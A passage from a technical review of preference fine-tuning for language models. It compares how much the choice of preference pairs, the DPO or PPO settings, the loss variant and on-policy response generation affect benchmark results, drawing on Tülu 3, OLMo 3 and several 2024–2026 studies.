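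Together, the experiments suggest checking first that the labels are mostly right, then that the gap between chosen and rejected responses is clear, and finally that the chosen responses are at least roughly as good as the model's own. Ivison and colleagues' three subsets shared one source of labels and had gaps of unknown size, so they provide little evidence about the last two.

### The pairs behind OLMo 3

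Ai2 has applied the idea to its OLMo 3 Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes their preference data as high-contrast pairs. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the chosen response in the 7B model's set is a reasoning text by Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one is by the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. That report documents another model trained on the same pairs.

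| Benchmark | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| Mean change over all 17 benchmarks | | +2.2 | | +2.0 |

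DPO improved 11 of the 17 scores at 7B and 14 at 32B. Both models got worse at following precise instructions, but later reinforcement learning more than reversed the decline. The result confirms that pairs built for contrast work on a released model. It doesn't test the bolder part of the hypothesis, because Qwen3 32B is stronger than either SFT model on most of the benchmarks. The pairs therefore have good chosen responses as well as a wide gap, and Pan and colleagues would also have predicted a gain.

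DPO can fail for reasons unrelated to the preference data, even when the pairs have a wide gap. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. DPO on the OLMo 3 pairs at first left it less accurate than its SFT model, although the same recipe had not done so in a model without experts. The developers suspected the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, which they had set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. With that mechanism on, 54% of tokens went to a different main expert than in the SFT model. Turning it off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved the model's helpfulness without harming its reasoning.

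### Judges, prompts and preference variance

Most other choices in building a dataset have smaller effects. During the development of Tülu 3, Ai2 had five judge models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then ran DPO on each version. The average scores were 57.3 with GPT-4o, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. A developer could use the cheapest judge and lose less than a point.

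In the Tülu 3 tests on dataset size, adding new prompts helped more than adding new pairings of old responses. Prompts the model had not seen during supervised fine-tuning also did slightly better than the same number of reused ones, though the best mixture contained both. Ai2 improved results further by keeping the prompts from existing datasets such as HelpSteer2 and replacing the responses and labels. It replaced both at once, so the test doesn't show which change helped.

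Prompts also differ in how much they can teach. Asked whether it is an AI, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and no pair of such answers is informative. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this with the variance of predicted preferences:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{\,y_i,\,y_j \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)\big]$$

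The model writes several responses to each prompt (five in the main analysis of Guo and colleagues), and an external reward model predicts how likely each response is to beat each of the others. If all the responses are equally good, every prediction is 0.5 and the variance of the predictions is zero. The variance reaches its maximum, 0.25, when there are two responses and one is certain to win. Guo et al. prove that the size of the DPO gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. A prompt with almost no variance therefore has a small gradient, but the bound doesn't guarantee a large gradient when the variance is high. The bound also falls slowly as the variance shrinks. Cutting the variance to 1/125 lowers the bound only to a fifth.

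They ranked the prompts of a dataset by variance and trained on the top half, the bottom half or a random half, pairing each prompt's highest-reward response with its lowest-reward one. On AlpacaEval 2, the top half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points across two models and two datasets. Selecting by variance also beat selecting the prompts with the widest reward gap, by 0.4 to 2.1 points in six comparisons. In two of the six, even the half with the lowest variance beat the widest-gap half. This fits the earlier finding by Djuhera and colleagues that keeping only the pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered scores.

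Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 24.8 on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO, 32.5 after DPO on all the original UltraFeedback pairs, and 34.3 after DPO on only the pairs from the tenth of the prompts with the highest variance. Guo and colleagues present this as a way to save on human annotation, but GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels, so the experiment doesn't test the method on human labels. The evidence is also limited to AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, both scored by judge models. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of pairs changed AlpacaEval 2 scores far more than it changed scores on tests of knowledge and math.

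## Changing the algorithm or its settings while the data stays fixed

Most of the experiments that compared preference pairs ran DPO with a single learning rate and a single $\beta$, which assumes that these settings suit every dataset about equally well. Experiments that keep the pairs fixed and change the training test this assumption. They also measure how much the training changes the results, which is the baseline that the effect of changing the data must exceed.

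### Eleven runs on UltraFeedback

Before settling on a recipe for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained an early version of the model eleven times, on UltraFeedback each time. They tried PPO, DPO and two variants of DPO, called SimPO and length-normalized DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. Its loss includes a target margin $\gamma$ by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's. Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model but divides each response's implicit reward by the response's length in tokens.

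The learning rates below are in millionths, and a pass is one run through the data. The score is the average over the team's development benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Passes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.0325 | 1 | 54.5 |
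| PPO | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| | 0.5 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| | 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The six runs of length-normalized DPO span 10.5 points, while the best runs of the four algorithms span only 4.4, from 52.9 for SimPO to 57.3 for length-normalized DPO. A developer who had tried length-normalized DPO only with $\beta = 2$ would have called it the worst method by far.

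Length-normalized DPO also had more runs (six) than SimPO and PPO (two each) or ordinary DPO (one). The team tuned it further because it was the only method that beat the SFT model. That is a sensible way to find a good recipe, but it makes the table a poor ranking of algorithms, since the best of six runs will usually score higher than a single run. Ranked by average score instead, DPO comes first with 55.2, followed by PPO with 55.0, length-normalized DPO with 54.1 and SimPO with 52.4.

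Cutting training from three passes to one, with nothing else changed, raised length-normalized DPO's score from 53.4 to 57.3. The only run of ordinary DPO used three passes. Ordinary DPO might have improved by a similar amount with one pass, in which case the number of passes would explain much of the 2.1-point gap between the two methods.

### What length normalization does

The DPO loss compares two implicit rewards, and each is a sum over tokens. Length normalization turns the sum into an average:

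$$\bar{s}_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The model has learned nothing about which response is better. But under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.1, so the implied probability that the chosen response is better rises from 50% to 57%. With length normalization and $\beta = 5$, both rewards are 0.05 and the probability stays at 50%.

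Ordinary DPO can therefore lower its loss just by favoring longer responses when the chosen responses are generally longer, which is common because both people and judge models tend to prefer long answers. Lambert and colleagues expect normalization to help for this reason.

It also explains why the $\beta$ values in the table look so different. For a pair of responses of $|y|$ tokens each, $\beta = 5$ with normalization has the same effect as $\beta = 5/|y|$ without it, which is 0.04 for 125 tokens and 0.01 for 500.

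The original DPO paper proposed length normalization, but according to Lambert and colleagues, nobody found settings that made it work well until the SimPO paper in 2024. Someone comparing DPO variants in early 2024 could easily have dismissed a method that Ai2 later chose for its released models.

### DPO on a grid of settings

Mahadik and colleagues published the largest study of DPO's own settings in October 2026. They used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on the same example answers and then ran DPO on 258,622 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset that Ai2 built for OLMo 3. They tested every size with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 millionths) and $\beta$ (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04), and extended the grid where a size seemed to need other values. Including a repeat on UltraFeedback and some Llama models,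 the study used 142 training runs and about 8,450 hours of computing on NVIDIA H100 chips.

They scored each model on 11 benchmarks. One of the chat benchmarks gives Elo ratings, where the difference between two models' ratings implies how often one would beat the other. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points, so the best model would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, a win rate of 73.3%. If that gain refers to the best settings, the model trained with the worst settings rated about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it about two times out of three.

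All these runs used the same pairs, loss and starting model. In a study that tried only one combination of settings per dataset, a spread like this could be mistaken for a difference between datasets.

The best learning rate also varied with model size. The rate with the best average result across all benchmarks was 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.7 billion parameters and 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 14 billion, a twentyfold drop. The smallest model did best at 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the best rate did not fall steadily with size. The rate for the 1.7-billion model was the highest the researchers tried.

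Mahadik and colleagues use a figure they call regret to measure how well settings chosen on one model work on another. Regret is 0 if the chosen settings are the best of the nine on the new model, and 1 if they are the worst. Settings chosen at 1.7 billion parameters had a regret of 0.997 at 4 billion, but settings chosen at 0.6 billion had a regret of only 0.287 at 8 billion, a much larger jump in size. Between Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size, the rankings of the nine settings were positively correlated for the smallest pair (0.67) but negatively correlated for the two larger pairs (−0.67 and −0.40).

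#### Choosing settings without a full search

Choosing the settings with the lowest DPO loss on held-out preference pairs worked badly. Across the five model sizes, these settings had an average regret of 0.53 on all benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, they were the worst of all for chat.

One reason is that $\beta$ is part of the loss formula, so losses from runs with different values of $\beta$ are on different scales. But comparing learning rates only within the same $\beta$ did not solve the problem, because the correlation between low loss and good benchmark scores then ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. A lower loss means that the model better separates the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset, whereas the benchmarks measure the responses it writes itself.

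Short trial runs were a better guide to the best settings. After 600 of about 2,030 updates, the ranking of the settings already resembled the final one, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90. At 4 billion parameters, choosing the top-ranked settings at that point would have found the best ones, whereas reusing the best settings from the 1.7-billion-parameter model would have given nearly the worst result. To compare datasets fairly, researchers could use short runs to tune DPO for each one, with much less compute than a full search.

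### Settings that suit one dataset and not another

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine-run grid with 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs instead of the Dolci pairs, starting from the same SFT models. In the table, each pair of settings gives the learning rate in millionths, then $\beta$, and the winner is the run with the best average over all 11 benchmarks.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci settings used on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback settings used on Dolci |
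|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For each of the two largest models, the best settings for either dataset were the worst for the other. Each run used only one random seed, so some of the rankings could be luck. But if the rankings were pure noise, the best settings for one dataset would be the worst for the other about one time in nine, so this would be unlikely to happen in all four cases.

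The cause is less certain. One pass over the Dolci pairs takes about 2,030 updates, while one pass over UltraFeedback takes only about 470. A higher learning rate on UltraFeedback may partly make up for the shorter training, in which case the effect would come from the dataset's size, not its content. The grid is also too narrow to locate the optimum, since every winner on Dolci has the lowest $\beta$ in the grid and every winner on UltraFeedback has the highest learning rate. Mahadik and colleagues warn that one pair of datasets can't show how common such reversals are.

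Regret also does not show how many points were lost, because it is measured relative to the best and worst runs in each grid. A regret of 1.00 could mean a large or small drop.

The finding makes it harder to trust dataset comparisons that use fixed settings. When Djuhera and colleagues ran the same DPO recipe on five datasets of very different sizes, the scores reflected both how good each dataset was and how well it fit the recipe. The highest-scoring dataset, TuluDPO, comes from the Tülu 3 project, which had chosen that data and its DPO settings together.

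#### The learning rate in Tülu 3 70B

In trials of the 70B Tülu 3 model, which of two preference mixtures did better depended on the learning rate. The earlier mixture combined UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, instruction-following pairs and pairs containing the model's own responses. Lambert and colleagues tried it at four learning rates, and tried the mixture they finally chose at two.

| Learning rate (millionths) | Earlier mixture | Final mixture |
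|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.74 | 71.14 |
| 0.2 | 71.17 | 74.35 |
| 0.15 | 71.12 | – |
| 0.1 | 71.06 | – |

When the mixtures share a rate, the final one is either 1.6 points behind or, at a rate of 0.2, 3.2 points ahead. When each uses its own best rate, the final mixture is 1.6 points ahead. This last comparison is the most useful to a developer, who can adjust the rate when adopting a new dataset. The lead could be larger, because the final mixture was not tested at rates below 0.2.

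The earlier mixture scored almost the same at the three lowest learning rates. A team that had tested only those rates would have concluded that the learning rate hardly matters.

#### How $\beta$ can create or remove an effect of the data

$\beta$ can change how much better one kind of preference pair works than another, even when the same kind works better at every setting. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints an experiment from *β-DPO* (2024), which trained on two kinds of pairs. In low-gap pairs the chosen response is only slightly better than the rejected one, and in high-gap pairs it is much better. The figures are win rates in percent.

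| Training pairs | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low gap | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| High gap | 7 | 28 | 31 |

Low-gap pairs are ahead by 36 points at $\beta = 0.1$, by 9 at 0.3 and by 2 at 0.5. All three correctly measure the effect of the data, so the choice of pairs can seem to decide everything or make almost no difference, depending on $\beta$.

Fan and colleagues explain this by the size of the gradient from each pair, which determines how strongly that pair changes the model. In SimPO and similar losses, it is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the model's current margin in favor of the chosen response, before multiplying by $\beta$. For a pair that the model already orders correctly, with $\Delta = 0.5$, this expression falls from 0.38 to 0.07 when $\beta$ rises from 5 to 10. For a pair in the wrong order, with $\Delta = -0.5$,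 it rises from 4.6 to 9.9. Doubling $\beta$ therefore roughly doubles the weight of pairs the model gets wrong and removes most of the weight of those it gets right.

In effect, $\beta$ selects data during training. Raising it is similar to deleting the easy pairs from the dataset, although researchers would record the first as a change of algorithm and the second as a change of data.

Fan and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with SimPO and varied the margin $\gamma$. Lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on low-gap pairs, while the rate on high-gap pairs stayed between 30% and 31.5%. They conclude that the right margin depends on the gap in the data.

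That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it, because $\beta$ was 2 for the low-gap pairs and 10 for the high-gap pairs. SimPO multiplies the chosen response's lead in average log-probability per token by $\beta$ before comparing it with the margin. With $\beta = 2$, a margin of 6 requires a lead of 3, meaning that the tokens of the chosen response should be about 20 times as probable as those of the rejected one. With $\beta = 10$, it requires a lead of 0.6, or a factor of about 1.8. The collapse on low-gap pairs could come entirely from an impossible target.

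### PPO with and without its implementation details

PPO has more parts than DPO and can fail in more ways. Xu and colleagues started with a public implementation of PPO and added three techniques one after another.

- Advantage normalization. The advantage is the difference between how well a response turned out and how well the value model had predicted it would turn out. Normalization rescales the advantages in each batch so that their average is 0 and their spread is 1, which keeps the updates at a similar size.
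- A larger batch. Each update then averages over more responses and is less noisy. The starting point was 64.
- A moving reference model. Its weights slowly follow those of the model in training, where the standard method keeps them frozen.

They tested each version on conversation with the 7B Llama 2, measured by a reward score, and on programming with the 34B Code Llama. The programming columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts for APPS and within 1,000 for CodeContest.

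| Version | HH-RLHF reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

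With the same training data, basic PPO solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems and the full version solved 44.4%. The two versions differ in details that many papers mention only in an appendix, if at all. DPO trained on the model's own programs solved 34.2%, about 16 points more than basic PPO and 10 fewer than full PPO. On the interview and competition problems, too, whether PPO or DPO did better depended on the version of PPO.

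Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the biggest benefit, especially for code. In their results, however, advantage normalization adds more than the larger batch does at every level of APPS, and it accounts for 20 of the 26 points gained on introductory problems. Some of this may come from the order in which they added the techniques, since a larger batch might have fixed some of the same problems if they had added it first. The APPS reward probably also matters, because it is either 0 or 10 and can produce very large raw advantages.

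On the HH-RLHF conversation data, basic PPO already scored 0.706 against DPO's 0.611, and all three techniques together added only 0.012. PPO's lead on this dataset therefore hardly depends on how well the researchers tuned these techniques, whereas its lead on code depends on that completely.

The moving reference model stabilizes training, but it also changes the effect of the KL penalty. In the standard objective, the penalty keeps the model close to the SFT model. If the reference moves during training, the penalty still limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually go. Xu and colleagues want this because a model tied to its starting point can't improve much on hard problems. However, the theoretical equivalence of PPO and DPO assumes a fixed reference, so it doesn't apply to the version of PPO that did best in this table.

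#### Value models and KL penalties in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues found that results were similarly sensitive to settings in the last stage of Tülu 3, where they used PPO on problems with checkable answers. The model received a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the GSM8K training questions, they compared initializing the value model from a general reward model and from the DPO model they were training. They also tried six KL penalties from 0.1 to 0.001. Initializing from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and higher average scores across all benchmarks. Adding a reward model's scores to the reward for correct answers made the results noisier and lowered the GSM8K scores.

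Weaker penalties usually let the model drift further and lowered its average score, even as it improved on the training questions. A weak penalty might therefore appear best in a comparison based only on math, while a stronger one would look better on the average score.

### What an untuned algorithm hides

An untuned method can inflate the algorithm's share of the variance. It can also create an interaction between algorithm and dataset that better tuning would remove, if its settings happen to suit one dataset better than another. Readers can't detect either problem from the final table, because a low score could come from bad tuning or a bad algorithm.

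The PPO runs in the Tülu 3 sweep may be an example. They used a batch size of 64, at which Xu and colleagues' basic PPO did badly on code, and PPO finished slightly behind the SFT model. In a later test on another mixture, Ai2 raised the batch size to 224 but did not tune the reward model, and PPO finished slightly behind DPO. Two near ties under different conditions are reasonable evidence that PPO has no large built-in advantage at Ai2's level of effort.

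Published experiments also depend on public software. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in 2024 that several prominent people he knew considered the open-source tools for large-scale preference training with PPO and related methods largely broken. He had also gathered from private conversations that PPO could outperform DPO by "well more than 5% on average", though he noted that such claims leave out which benchmarks the companies used. These second-hand reports are weak evidence because they come without data, but they suggest that the performance gaps in academic papers apply to academic implementations of PPO, which may be weaker than those in industry.

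Poorly chosen settings can also make DPO look worse than it is. Mahadik and colleagues found DPO settings that left a model worse than it was before training. Anyone comparing PPO with DPO at those settings would have concluded that DPO does harm.

### Variants of DPO

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, and nearly every paper that introduces one reports that it beats the others. *ξ-DPO* (Fan and colleagues, May 2026) is typical, but its table is more useful than most because it lists results for the same model on two versions of the same data.

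Their variant replaces SimPO's two settings with one. It takes the average log-probability per token of the chosen and rejected responses, $a_w$ and $a_l$, and divides the difference by the size of the sum:

$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

Multiplying both averages by $\beta$ would leave $m$ unchanged, so $m$ does not depend on $\beta$. It always lies between −1 and 1. Training pulls $m$ towards a target $\xi$. Before training, the developer computes $m$ for every pair with the starting model, then sets $\xi$ to the 95th percentile of these values for low-gap datasets and the 99.9th percentile for high-gap datasets.

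Several of the other methods in the table appeared earlier in comparisons by Yeh and Li. R-DPO is DPO with a penalty on length, and AlphaDPO adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair. The first two columns start from Llama 3 8B Instruct and use pairs based on UltraFeedback prompts, but a stronger reward model selected the pairs in the second column. The Mistral model has its own set of pairs. All scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

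| Method | Llama 3 8B, original pairs | Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0 | 24.0 | 19.0 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 51.9 | 20.3 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 22.3 |
| CPO | 29.6 | 36.5 | 26.2 |
| KTO | 38.3 | 41.4 | 19.4 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 36.5 | 24.0 |
| R-DPO | 40.3 | 51.6 | 21.4 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 55.6 | 30.2 |
| AlphaDPO | 46.6 | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| ξ-DPO | 47.1 | 57.5 | 33.2 |

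If a developer already uses DPO on the original Llama pairs, switching to the better-selected pairs adds 11.7 points, and changing the loss adds at most 6.9. Averaged over all nine methods, the better pairs add 8.5 points and the gap between two methods is 9.0, so the two choices matter about equally in this table. But the gap between methods comes largely from CPO, ORPO, IPO and KTO, which do much worse than DPO on Llama. These four also gain only 3 to 7 points from the better pairs, while the other five gain 10 to 12. Among those five, the better pairs add 11.5 points on average, and the average gap between methods is 3.9.

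The ranking of the variants changes with the model. CPO and ORPO score well below DPO on Llama but above it on Mistral. Scores on MT-Bench, the other benchmark in the paper, barely differ between methods. The Llama models score 8.1 before training and between 8.0 and 8.3 after it, regardless of the loss.

Fan and colleagues say that ξ-DPO substantially outperforms existing methods. It wins two of the three columns above, by 0.5 and 0.9 points over AlphaDPO, and loses the other by 1.2. They also cite a 12% relative improvement over AlphaDPO on Mistral, but this is a gain of 3.9 points in the win rate without length control, so part of it may come from longer answers. Some table cells are empty, including every MT-Bench score for AlphaDPO, which suggests that they took at least some baseline results from earlier papers and did not rerun everything with equal care.

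The paper's ablation shows how sensitive a new loss can be to a small design choice. The loss uses a LeakyReLU, which nearly eliminates the training signal for pairs that have already passed the target. Without it, the AlpacaEval 2 score after training on the pairs from the stronger reward model falls from 57.5 to 21.7, below the untrained model's 24.0. This drop is larger than the gap between any two named methods in the table.

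#### Comparisons by people without a new loss

Researchers who are not promoting a loss tend to rate ordinary DPO higher than those who are. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, made preference pairs from GSM8K math problems. The chosen response is the next correct step in a solution, and the rejected response is the same step with its digits replaced at random. Falcon2-11B scored 55.4% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on the correct steps, and DPO on the pairs raised this to 58.9%. The researchers also tried KTO and ORPO and report that DPO gave better results than either.

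Lambert and colleagues found that SimPO scored 2.3 to 3.4 points below ordinary DPO. Fan and colleagues reported that it scored 2.0 to 9.9 points above, with the smallest lead on Gemma 2 9B, which the table above omits. The two results need not conflict. Lambert and colleagues averaged over a dozen benchmarks, most of them unrelated to chat, and tried only two settings for SimPO. The scores in *ξ-DPO* are for AlpacaEval 2 alone, and Fan and colleagues describe the SimPO results as the best after several rounds of careful tuning. Yeh and Li compared eight losses on four datasets and found that DPO gave the best result on two and ORPO on the other two. None of the newer variants won, which is consistent with *PORT*.

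Lambert argued in Interconnects that variants of the algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do. He noted that TRL, a widely used training library, offered seven loss functions for DPO at the time. His claim is consistent with the Tülu 2 experiments, in which switching between whole datasets changed the average by several points, and with the five strongest methods in Fan and colleagues' table. It doesn't hold for smaller changes to the data. In Yeh and Li's experiments, changing the loss mattered more than cleaning the pairs, and a poor variant can do as much harm as a poor dataset.

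The remark also leaves out the settings, which can matter more than the data or the algorithm. On UltraFeedback, changing $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data shifted the score of length-normalized DPO by more points than the gap between the best and worst of the 14 datasets on Tülu 2. The two ranges come from different models and benchmarks, so they aren't strictly comparable, and a competent developer would discard the worst settings after one trial. A dataset that makes a model unsafe is harder to notice, because the harm shows up only on a benchmark that tests for safety.

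## Training on responses the model wrote itself

Switching from DPO to PPO changes both the loss and the text the model learns from. PPO trains on responses the model has just written, while DPO trains on whatever its dataset contains, which is often text by other models. Who writes the responses seems to be a property of the data, since a developer can put the model's own responses into a DPO dataset, but in PPO the algorithm determines it. A comparison of PPO with ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs therefore changes both the algorithm and who wrote the training responses, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

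Running DPO on the model's own responses separates the two. If $S$ is a benchmark score, PPO's lead splits into two steps:

$$S_{\mathrm{PPO}} - S_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \big(S_{\mathrm{DPO,\,own}} - S_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big) + \big(S_{\mathrm{PPO}} - S_{\mathrm{DPO,\,own}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the source of the responses, and the second is the effect of the loss. The first bracket usually includes the effect of a reward model too, because new responses need labels. No one can measure the interaction between source and loss, because that would require applying PPO's loss to stored responses, and PPO is designed to use fresh ones.

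The term "on-policy" also covers several practices. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes a strict version, in which every new batch of pairs comes from the current model. Pan and colleagues also count pairs from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. They note that sampling throughout training requires frequent calls to a judge, and that generating one batch in advance and mixing it with stored pairs takes fewer resources.

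### The same loss, online and offline

In 2024, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online training, which draws new responses from the model as it changes, with offline training on a fixed set. They used the IPO loss in both cases. IPO resembles DPO but pushes the difference between the two log ratios towards a fixed target $m$:

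$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - m\Big)^2$$

The trained model was a T5 with 770 million parameters. A preference model with 11 billion parameters, used in place of human judges, labeled the stored pairs and later compared the trained models' responses with a fixed baseline's on 2,048 prompts. During online training, a smaller preference model, trained on the same stored pairs, labeled the new responses. Online training and training on the stored pairs therefore started with the same information about preferences.

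Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets (summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena), and it generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline but used one fixed group of settings online, so a lack of tuning for the offline runs is unlikely to explain the lead.

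They then saved every pair from an online run and trained on it offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Randomly shuffling them gave results little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where results came close to the online run. Light shuffling did not worsen results. The shuffled and unshuffled runs used the same pairs, labels and loss, so the difference comes from whether the model could plausibly have written each response when it trained on it. No fixed dataset has this property throughout training, which is a good reason to attribute at least part of the effect to the algorithm.

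High-quality responses did not make up for the mismatch. Pairs written by the final online model, which had a very high win rate, improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from an early online checkpoint worked better than pairs from an early and a late checkpoint. These results partly conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that raising the quality of the chosen responses improves results. One possible reason is that the small T5 model's own responses were too different from the strong ones for it to learn from them.

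Whether order matters also depends on the loss, which is an interaction between data and algorithm in the strict sense. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with plain fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, which is not designed to lower the probability of the worse one. Online training still led on most datasets, but the shuffled online pairs now matched it. Having the right responses in the dataset was enough with this loss, while with IPO the model also had to see them at the right time.

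The gap persisted in models with 3 and 11 billion parameters, though it narrowed slowly. All of these models are small and old by current standards. The study measures the effect of the responses' source, but it has no PPO runs, so it can't show how much of PPO's lead that effect explains.

### On-policy DPO against PPO

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, included PPO in their comparison. They also ran DPO on the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model trained on the same preference pairs as offline DPO.

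Their controlled tests used response length as the true reward, which makes success easy to measure.

- In Min Length, shorter is always better, so the best responses are ones the reference model rarely writes.
- In Mode Length, the best response is close to the dataset's average length of 203, which the reference model already produces often.
- Skew Length also rewards short responses, but 95% of the responses in the preference data are cut short, so the data look unlike the reference model's own output.

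On Min Length and Skew Length, on-policy DPO learned faster and got better final results than offline DPO, PPO and an on-policy method without a penalty for bad responses. On Mode Length, all the methods did about equally well. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that newly sampled responses matter when the starting model rarely produces the best behavior. The model then has to improve in steps, and each new batch gives it examples of better responses that it can already produce.

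Another experiment varied how fresh PPO's responses were. Each update used 64 responses, but the model generated between 64 and 256 at a time. With 256, it made four updates before generating more, so the last update used responses that were three updates old. Generating smaller batches more often gave better results on Min Length and Skew Length and made no clear difference on Mode Length. Fresher responses also gave better results in tests with Pythia-1.4B on a public preference dataset, using two other on-policy algorithms.

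Tajwar and colleagues caution that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO. They compared the two directly only on toy problems and the length tasks, where a reward model can easily learn the true reward.

### How much of PPO's lead comes from the responses

Experiments by Xu and colleagues give the best evidence of how much of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO comes from the training responses, and the share varies with the task. On HH-RLHF, running DPO on the model's own responses closed just over 60% of the gap, and the loss and other differences account for the rest. On SafeRLHF, it closed the whole gap in safety but none of it in helpfulness. On the CodeContest programming problems, it closed only about a seventh of the gap.

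On HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, the step that switched to the model's own responses also added a reward model, so the 60% is an upper limit on the effect of the response source alone. The code experiment avoids this problem because tests supplied the labels, but the model wrote its programs only once, before training. Several rounds of writing and training might have closed more of the gap.

In Tajwar and colleagues' Min Length and Skew Length tasks, PPO did worse than on-policy DPO, so the loss doesn't explain PPO's advantage and may have reduced it. In both Tülu 3 tests, PPO and DPO performed about equally, so there was no clear lead to explain.

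The update rule can still matter a great deal when the responses come from the same source, as the large gap between REINFORCE and PPO in the HelpSteer2 experiments showed. On current evidence, the source of the responses probably explains more than half of PPO's lead in conversation and safety, and much less of it in code. These tasks differ too much for an average to be informative.

### The Tülu 3 test

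Lambert and colleagues tested a cheap form of on-policy data on the 8B Tülu 3 model, using the same prompts for three sets of pairs:

- Off-policy: other models wrote both responses.
- On-policy: the SFT model wrote one response and another model wrote the other.
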